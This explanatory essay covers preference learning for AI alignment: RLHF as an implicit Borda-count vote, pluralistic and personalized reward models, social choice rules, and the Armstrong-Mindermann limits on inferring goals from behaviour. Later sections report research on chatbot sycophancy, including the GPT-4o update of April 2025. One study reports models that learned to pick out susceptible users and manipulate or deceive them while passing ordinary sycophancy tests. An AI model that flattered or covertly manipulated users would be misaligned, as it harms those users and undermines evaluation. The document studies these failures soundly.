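Even a perfect estimate of how generous people are may be the wrong thing for a machine to learn. Participants in this game were making their own soups, and the reward functions describe how they weighed these against a rival's. A kitchen assistant has no soup of its own, so there is no obvious reason for it to be as stingy as someone who does. This resembles Russell's complaint about the robot that drinks the coffee.

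Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those standards. They reject the common view that a system is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts in accordance with human values, when it satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Micah Carroll also led the 2019 cooking study.

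Their main reason is that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, under the influence of others, and revise them as their lives change. A machine that tries to satisfy someone's preferences has to choose between the ones they have now, the ones they will have later and the ones they would have if they knew more, and the preferences themselves don't determine which to choose. Combining many people's preferences is also difficult, because there may be no common scale for comparing them, and a majority can overlook harm to a minority.

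Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't presume to know what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending that one is best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. Other roles call for different standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

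These standards differ from what people usually do. Even if most drivers roll through stop signs, a car that follows the agreed rule stops. The standards also differ from norms, meaning what members of a group expect of each other, since a town can expect every family to hold a feast that no family wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many existing social norms are oppressive. They judge a standard by whether people could accept it in a fair agreement.

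The cooking game shows how far apart habit and agreement can be. Participants kept 84% of their onions. Suppose, though, that two cooks had to agree on a rule before they knew which side of the kitchen each would get, and that passing onions had these effects:

| Rule | Soups by left cook | Soups by right cook | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all onions | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Left cook passes some | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

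Each cook is equally likely to get either side, so each can expect 4 soups under the first rule and 4.5 under the second. Both cooks therefore have a reason to choose the second rule, even if most people on the left would keep their onions once the game began.

### When people don't agree

The best objection to this proposal is that people often won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the standards people *would* agree on if they negotiated. But predicting the outcome of a negotiation that never took place requires modelling what each party wants and how much they would concede. The prediction therefore depends on the same preferences the proposal was meant to move beyond, and most of the difficulty of inferring them remains.

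The prediction also depends on where the imagined negotiation starts. If the two cooks already know their places, the one on the left loses a soup by passing onions and has no reason to accept the second rule. If they don't know, both accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require the starting position to be fair, but the cooks' disagreement may be about which position is fair. They mention several philosophical accounts of fair agreement but don't choose between them. Whoever builds the system could therefore pick the account that gives the answer they prefer and present it as what everyone would have accepted.

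Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply that many uses of AI barely affect anyone but the user, so people who disagree can each have a system that follows their own goals. Nobody needs to negotiate over what Ana drinks. For systems that can seriously harm others, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards, and they argue that a few principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. This is plausible for rules as basic as stopping at a stop sign, but less convincing for the onions, where one side gains from the rule and the other loses.

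If people actually negotiate, nobody has to guess what they would accept, though someone still has to decide who takes part. An assistant that follows an agreed standard also still needs to understand individuals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect an assistant to learn each user's preferences as well as the rules for how to help, since a general agreement about kitchen assistants wouldn't cover whether a particular cook dislikes onions.

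## Chatbots trained on pooled ratings, and models of individual users

A general standard for kitchen assistants doesn't show whether a particular cook dislikes onions. Companies that train chatbots have the same problem on a much larger scale. They ask a limited number of people to compare answers, then use the pooled comparisons to train one chatbot for everybody. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model.

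### Four stages of training

| Stage | Training data | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text by a very large number of writers | A copy of a population's actions |
| Demonstrations | Sample answers by hired writers | A copy of a smaller population's actions |
| Reward modelling | Comparisons pooled from many raters | An estimate of a population's goals |
| Optimisation | Scores from the reward model | A policy that pursues those goals but stays close to the copied behaviour |

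In pretraining, a model learns to imitate everyone whose text is in the data. It can then continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. The developer therefore pays people to write good answers to sample requests, and trains the model to imitate those. This partly answers Russell's objection about the robot that drinks the coffee, since the writers show how to help someone else.

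In reward modelling, training switches from copying actions to inferring a goal. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the company fits one Bradley–Terry model to all their choices. The inferred goal isn't quite the raters' own, because companies tell raters which criteria to apply, such as being helpful or unbiased (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*).

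During optimisation, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to increase this quantity for each request $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $r(x,y)$ is its score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy learned from demonstrations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that policy. Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in chess and Diplomacy, and their formula for the best policy applies here, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of the human policy and $r$ in place of the expected reward.

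*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this formula in reverse. Any policy implies a set of rewards for which it would be the best policy. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit the raters' comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

### How pooled ratings act as votes

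Raters disagree, but a single reward model has to combine their preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if there is unlimited data and raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

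The proof is short. Let $p(a \succ b)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and let $\hat p(a \succ b)$ be the share that the fitted model predicts. Raising an answer's score improves the fit as long as the answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts. At the best fit, the totals must therefore match for every answer:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \hat p(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

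The model always predicts a higher total for an answer with a higher score, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Suppose people ask a chatbot how vaccines work, and it can reply with one sentence (A), a paragraph (B) or a full page (C). Of the raters, 55% rank the answers A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
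|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: a paragraph | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: a full page | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

Optimisation then exaggerates B's lead. If the three answers start out equally likely, the chatbot gives the paragraph 55% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1 and 99.5% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

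### When the compromise is a mistake

Choosing B, the paragraph, can be sensible if the chatbot must treat everyone alike, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% rank A, the single sentence, last. If everyone values their favourite at 2 points, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0, B averages 1.45 points and A only 1.1.

But suppose the 55% are glancing at their phones and have little use for more than a sentence. They value A at 10 points, B at 1 and C at 0. A is now worth 5.5 points on average, and B is still worth 1.45. The comparisons are the same in both situations, so the company can't tell from the data which one it is in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons that don't identify who made them.

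They also imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. If reading about the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the rest better off by 20 points, mentioning them is worth 3.2 points on average but still loses the vote by 80 to 20.

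In the vaccine example, B wins because of C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Suppose the company draws each answer in a pair at random, with A and B equally likely. B wins if the company draws C more than 10% of the time, and A wins if it draws C less often. More data would not help, because the result depends on which answers the company chose to show.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using scores they estimated from people's answers. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of those.

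Raters can also exploit the rule by lying. If the 55% pretended to like the full page better than the paragraph, B's average win rate would fall to 45%, and their favourite, A, would win with 55%.

### Estimating the average correctly

Some researchers keep a single ranking but try to make it match the average benefit to users. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard method gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who prefers one answer by 1 point picks it about 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 points picks it almost every time, so a preference ten times as strong looks only somewhat stronger in the data.

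The sign estimator chooses scores whose ranking agrees with as many individual comparisons as possible, regardless of how large the differences in score are. This gives the right ranking if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer, say, 3 points more than average, someone else likes it 3 points less. In that case, the answer that wins most comparisons against another also has the higher average value. The estimator ranks the vaccine answers A, B, C, and it doesn't require a record of who made which comparison.

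Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a summary of a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on roughly 13% of pairs of chatbot answers, and the sign estimator disagreed on fewer than 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator can tolerate some departure from it.

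It still fails under some departures, though. When there are only two options, both methods follow the majority, so the sign estimator would also leave out the Pell Grants. Aouad and colleagues illustrate the fault in RLHF with a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, but their own method also picks the wrong option there.

Shirali and colleagues avoid the symmetry assumption by collecting more information about raters. They divide users into types and try to learn the average reward across types. They prove that this average can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, but a developer who knows which comparisons came from the same rater can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it.

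If a rater of every type judges every pair, an exact method exists. Suppose there are $n$ types, and type $u$ values answer $y_2$ more highly than $y_1$ by $\Delta_u$ points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$\frac{P(\text{all types prefer } y_2)}{P(\text{all types prefer } y_1)} = \prod_{u} e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\,n\bar\Delta},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the differences. The unanimous judgements therefore reveal the average difference, and the developer can train on those alone.

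This wastes a lot of data. With three types whose differences are 1, 1 and −1, all three raters agree only about 20% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the policy directly in this way must discard every judgement that raters disagree on.

They tried the method on Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, with three artificial types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. As an alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more training and storage.

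### Representing the range of views

Even a perfect average gives everyone the same answer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models and give each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the vaccine example, two models are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C, with a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 0.45.

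Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can come close to this for any population. The number of models needed to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. In practice, they add models one at a time and train each on the error left by the earlier ones.

The method doesn't need raters' identities, but it does need several raters to judge each pair. The researchers used four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. In one of them, the scores came from models instead of people. Two to four reward models were enough to match the splits in opinion better than any single model that always picks a side. Such a model is easy to beat, because it is off by at least 37 percentage points on a pair that divides people 63 to 37. A single Bradley–Terry model also predicts splits, though in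 the vaccine example it was off by 18 points on A against B.

The models in a calibrated set may not correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same comparison results. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison between two answers splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though half the people now rank B first and nobody ranks A first.

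In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that limit and work out the largest each group could be. The share of people who rank an answer first can't be larger than the share who prefer it to any one rival. So they take each answer's lowest win rate against any rival and make the chatbot give answers in proportion to those rates. For the vaccine answers, the lowest win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so the chatbot gives A 55% of the time, B 45%, and C never. These percentages exactly match the shares of people who rank each answer first, though with other rankings the match may only be close.

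In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the films that RLHF recommended beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but RLHF gave zero probability to some films that people had ranked first. The new method's recommendations won only 60% of the time, but it gave every film a probability of at least about half its share of first choices. A single setting lets designers choose a point between these extremes.

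Matching the population's range of views does surprisingly little for the person who is asking.

| What the chatbot gives | People who get their first choice | People who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always B, as in standard RLHF | 45% | 0% |
| Always A, as with the sign estimator | 55% | 45% |
| A 55% of the time and B 45%, at random | about 50% | about 25% |
| Each person's favourite | 100% | 0% |

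Choosing at random repeats the mistake of the canteen machine that sometimes gave Ana a soda when there was plenty of water. It makes more sense when variety is the aim, and Halpern and colleagues suggest it for stories and pictures. For open-ended advice, they suggest showing the user several answers at once.

Disagreement among raters can also help identify harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Their data mixed judgements of which answer was more helpful with judgements of which was less harmful. On requests written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Judging answers by the low end of the new model's range cut this to 13%, and accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless requests fell only from 68% to 66%.

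### A reward model for each user

A chatbot has to learn something about each person to give them their favourite answer. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user's tastes with a short list of numbers, $z$, much as Maia4All describes a chess player's style. One network estimates $z$ from a few of the user's comparisons, and the reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same answer can get different scores for different users. The Bradley–Terry formula otherwise stays the same.

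Both networks learn from many users, so a new user has to answer only about two to eight questions. The first network also estimates the uncertainty in $z$, so the system can pick the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

The table shows how often the reward models predicted simulated users' choices correctly.

| Simulated users | Language model | Pooled reward model | Personal reward model |
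|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| The same two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four types, who each value a different quality | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Two types, who mostly agree about pets | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |

The gains of 25 points or more come from a test that strongly favours personal models. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than guessing. With four types of simulated user, some users still agreed on some pairs, and the gain was 8 points. Real people also have more complicated tastes than simulated users who each care about one quality.

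Later methods use more data from each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a shared starting point that adapts quickly to new users. It uses conversations in which people rated chatbot answers, and summaries of Reddit posts. For the summaries, it learns from 100 or 150 comparisons by each training user, then uses 50 to adapt to a new user. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes another approach, which treats each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.

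Fifty comparisons are far fewer than the 5,000 games that a personal chess model needed in 2022, because most of the information comes from other users' data. They are still more than most people would willingly provide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the leading reward models have significant difficulty predicting what individual users prefer.

A company can use personal reward models without training a separate chatbot for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists cheaper options, such as adding a small personal module to a shared chatbot or using the user's reward model to steer the chatbot as it writes. The simplest is to have the shared chatbot write several answers and send the one that the user's reward model scores highest. This can't help if none of the answers suits the user.

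### Gârbacea's case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training should be only a temporary stage. Pooled training optimises for an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the chatbot learns to be direct, and the 40% lose out every time. More people lose out on at least one feature as more features are considered. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated features, such as directness, length and formality, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

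The raters are also a poor sample of the users. Gârbacea notes that a few thousand people, mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated populations, provide ratings for systems that serve billions. Gârbacea also reports that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than others on LaMP, a test of how well language models adapt to individual users.

Gârbacea claims that personalising helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. This is right for tone and length, since nobody suffers if Ana gets shorter answers than her neighbour. It is less clear for requests that affect other people, such as the request for rhino horn in the example from Russell's book.

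Critics worry that personal chatbots would undermine shared standards, because a chatbot that behaves differently for every user is harder for regulators to audit or check for fairness. Gârbacea responds by proposing "bounded personalization", in which style, format and level of detail can adapt freely, but sensitive subjects and questions of value need safeguards, such as letting users see and change what the system has learned. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protections against harm to others would stay the same for everyone.

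This is a good answer for clear cases, but the boundary is harder to draw when third parties are affected only by many users together. Someone who wants political news from a single point of view harms nobody in one conversation, but millions of such users could leave a country without enough common ground for a debate. Gârbacea recognises this danger and wants personalised systems to keep showing people different views. She also points out that many people would rather not live in a bubble, and a personal model could learn that preference too.

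Privacy is a harder problem, because a good personal model is a detailed profile. A system may be able to infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless. In chess, a hundred games were enough to pick out one player among 400, so removing names from stored preferences may not make them anonymous. Gârbacea proposes collecting less data, training on users' own devices where possible, and letting people inspect, correct and delete their profiles.

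Cost is now a much weaker objection to modeling individual users. A personal module can be tiny compared with the model it modifies, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these modules from one graphics processor. New users are still difficult because the system has no data on them yet, but a pooled model is a reasonable place to start.

Gârbacea is least convincing on manipulation. A system that has learned which arguments work on someone could use them to change what that person wants. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation. But outsiders have a better chance of noticing the biases of a shared chatbot, because they can ask it the same questions and compare the answers. Manipulation is much harder to detect when a chatbot pushes each user in a different direction. Personal ratings may not protect the user either,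 since people sometimes rate flattery highly.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Even with Gârbacea's boundaries, a company has to decide what should stay the same for everyone, and people disagree about that too. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, to help make such decisions. Standard RLHF already applies a voting rule, though its designers didn't choose it deliberately.

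The choice can determine the result. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which is A's over B, so B wins.

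No rule is best in every respect. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, the only way to combine people's rankings into a group ranking and meet a short list of reasonable conditions is to let one person dictate the result. One condition is that the group's choice between A and B should not depend on what people think of C. The Borda count violates this condition in the vaccine example.

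Conitzer and colleagues think near-copies matter especially for chatbots, which can easily produce several answers that differ by a few words. They compare this to a group choosing where to eat. Suppose 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and only first choices count, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The Borda count is also badly vulnerable to near-copies, though in a different way.

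One proposal is to add an explicit voting step to RLHF. A small jury could rank the answers to each request, a voting rule chosen by the developers would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. Alternatively, the developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a sample that represents everyone the system affects.

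The second design uses models of individuals to make a collective decision, so a developer doesn't have to choose between personal and pooled learning. It would also let the developer correct for having too many wealthy students among the raters. If most of the people affected were wealthy, however, the developer would still need a rule that accounts for how much each person could gain or lose.

A voting rule can also make lying less useful. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system uses the average, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving a 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whether that rater gives a 3 or a 0.

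In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) suggest using the standards of social choice theory to audit trained systems as well as to design them. They warn that a system trained to meet such a standard may violate it without anyone noticing, so testing has to continue after training.

Developers may also be able to postpone choosing a rule. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method for preparing a small set of policies that includes one close to the best for each of many ways of weighing people's interests. People can then compare what the policies do, which is easier than debating formulas, but someone still has to pick a policy.

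Groups that can't agree could have separate AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues think this is sometimes appropriate, but warn that separate systems could divide people further and might come into conflict if their goals differ. Some decisions can't be split between groups, such as how a government system should treat all of a country's citizens.

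## When a person's clicks and ratings misstate what the person wants

No voting rule can correct a mistake that most raters share. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan brilliant, even though honest criticism would have been more useful. AI researchers call such flattery sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with a user who is wrong.

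### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

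OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

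OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to each signal, but some invented numbers show how this could happen.

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Total with 80% weight on main score | Total with 40% weight on main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Both signals give each answer the same score throughout. Only the weights change, and that is enough for training to start favouring flattery.

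The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people's liking for flattery had distorted the reward, it would have distorted these measures too.

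OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small updates. In its first account, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

### How individual ratings changed everyone's chatbot

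A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer. OpenAI used these reactions to train a single model for a service with 500 million weekly users. Pooling ratings cancels out tastes that differ, such as a preference for long or short answers, but keeps any taste that most people share, even a weak one. For the same reason, the chess model Maia keeps the mistakes that players have in common.

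Optimisation can then turn a weak preference among users into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose 52% of users prefer a flattering answer and 48% prefer an honest one, which gives flattery a lead of 0.08 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either answer before training becomes more likely to flatter everyone, including the users who prefer honesty. It flatters 83% of the time when $\lambda$, the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, is 0.05, and 98% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.02.

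It isn't clear how widely people share the taste for agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries to study differences in values.

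Raters often favored agreement most when the user was right, which is reasonable. But when users made moral or personal claims that didn't hold up, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The bias therefore depends a lot on whom a company asks and how. The researchers did not train models on these comparisons, so they could not measure how much flattery training on each dataset would produce.

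Designers can also reward flattery without human ratings. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score answers for qualities such as supportiveness, using marking guides written by another AI. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting people's factual errors. The researchers picked 20 qualities because they were likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on each. After 1,000 training steps, these models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite qualities.

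### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Twitter's feed already learned from each user separately, as OpenAI's mistake might suggest a system should. By April 2023 it ranked tweets by predicting ten things each user might do, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including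 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Measure | Twitter's feed compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| How warmly readers felt towards their political opponents | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
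| How much readers wanted such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so their clicks carried some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, though, they preferred the plain list of recent ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so time on the site was a poor guide to what they thought of its political content.

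The researchers also reordered each person's tweets, about 20 per person, to put first the ones that person said they wanted. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

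The study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show whether the feed changed anyone's opinions for long. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of their algorithms on how people felt about political opponents.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal goals

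Milli and colleagues had to decide whether people's clicks or their survey answers were the better guide to what they wanted, and the data could not decide this for them. The same difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer goals from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with two parts, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the procedure that turns what the person wants into actions, including any mistakes. The person's policy is then

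$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

Even if people never made mistakes, their choices would leave some ambiguity about what they want. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best action. Some disappears once the observer has seen the person choose in enough different situations. The problem is much worse when people make mistakes of an unknown kind, because every reward function then fits any behaviour. To prove this, take a planner $p$ that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy $\pi$, so that $\pi = p(R)$ for every $R$.

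Suppose Ben compares a flattering answer with a critical one, and picks flattery nine times out of ten. Here are three explanations of the same choice:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery, by 2.2 points | He usually picks what he wants more ($\beta = 1$) |
| Criticism, by 2.2 points | He usually picks what he wants less ($\beta = -1$) |
| Neither | He has a habit of picking flattery nine times out of ten |

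In the noisy-choice formula from the canteen example, behaviour depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the value of an option, so the first two explanations predict the same choices. The third predicts them too. But a machine should flatter Ben if the first is right and criticise him if the second is right, while under the third it makes no difference to him which the machine does.

More observations of Ben wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

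Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that predicts everything Ben does needs only a few more lines to become "Ben wants exactly what he does", "Ben wants the opposite" or "Ben wants nothing". A realistic account has to include much more, such as how strongly flattery sways him on each subject, so it is probably longer. Even if someone found the realistic account, reversing both its goals and its planner would produce another that fits equally well and is about the same length.

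People still manage to judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. A designer has to supply some too, and setting $\beta$ above zero is one. It rules out the second explanation of Ben by assuming that people tend towards what they want and that worse mistakes are rarer. This works for occasional slips, but it treats a steady weakness for flattery as a real desire for it. The rearranged Twitter feed relies on a different assumption, that survey answers are closer than clicks to what people want, though economists have often assumed the reverse.

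### When a system knows more about the user

Learning more about a user might help a chatbot discover that he wants honest criticism, but also that flattery works on him. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward a harmful answer. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model learned to recognise them from background information and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

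Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a manipulative answer earns 1 point from each of them and loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving it to everybody earns an average of −0.96 points, so a model that can't tell users apart learns to avoid it. A model that can tell them apart has an incentive to manipulate the susceptible 2%, because doing so raises its average from 0 to 0.02 points.

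The trained models often did no worse than before on ordinary tests for sycophancy, because they behaved harmfully only with certain users. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop this. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such users when they exist, but not how common they are.

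Chatbots increasingly store facts about their users, and two studies have measured how this affects flattery. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from an internet forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

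| Model | Sycophantic answers without any context | Change with a profile of the user, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant |

Knowledge of the user may not be the main cause of these increases. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The students' full conversations contained more information but had a much smaller effect on the first three models. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy in three of the five models.

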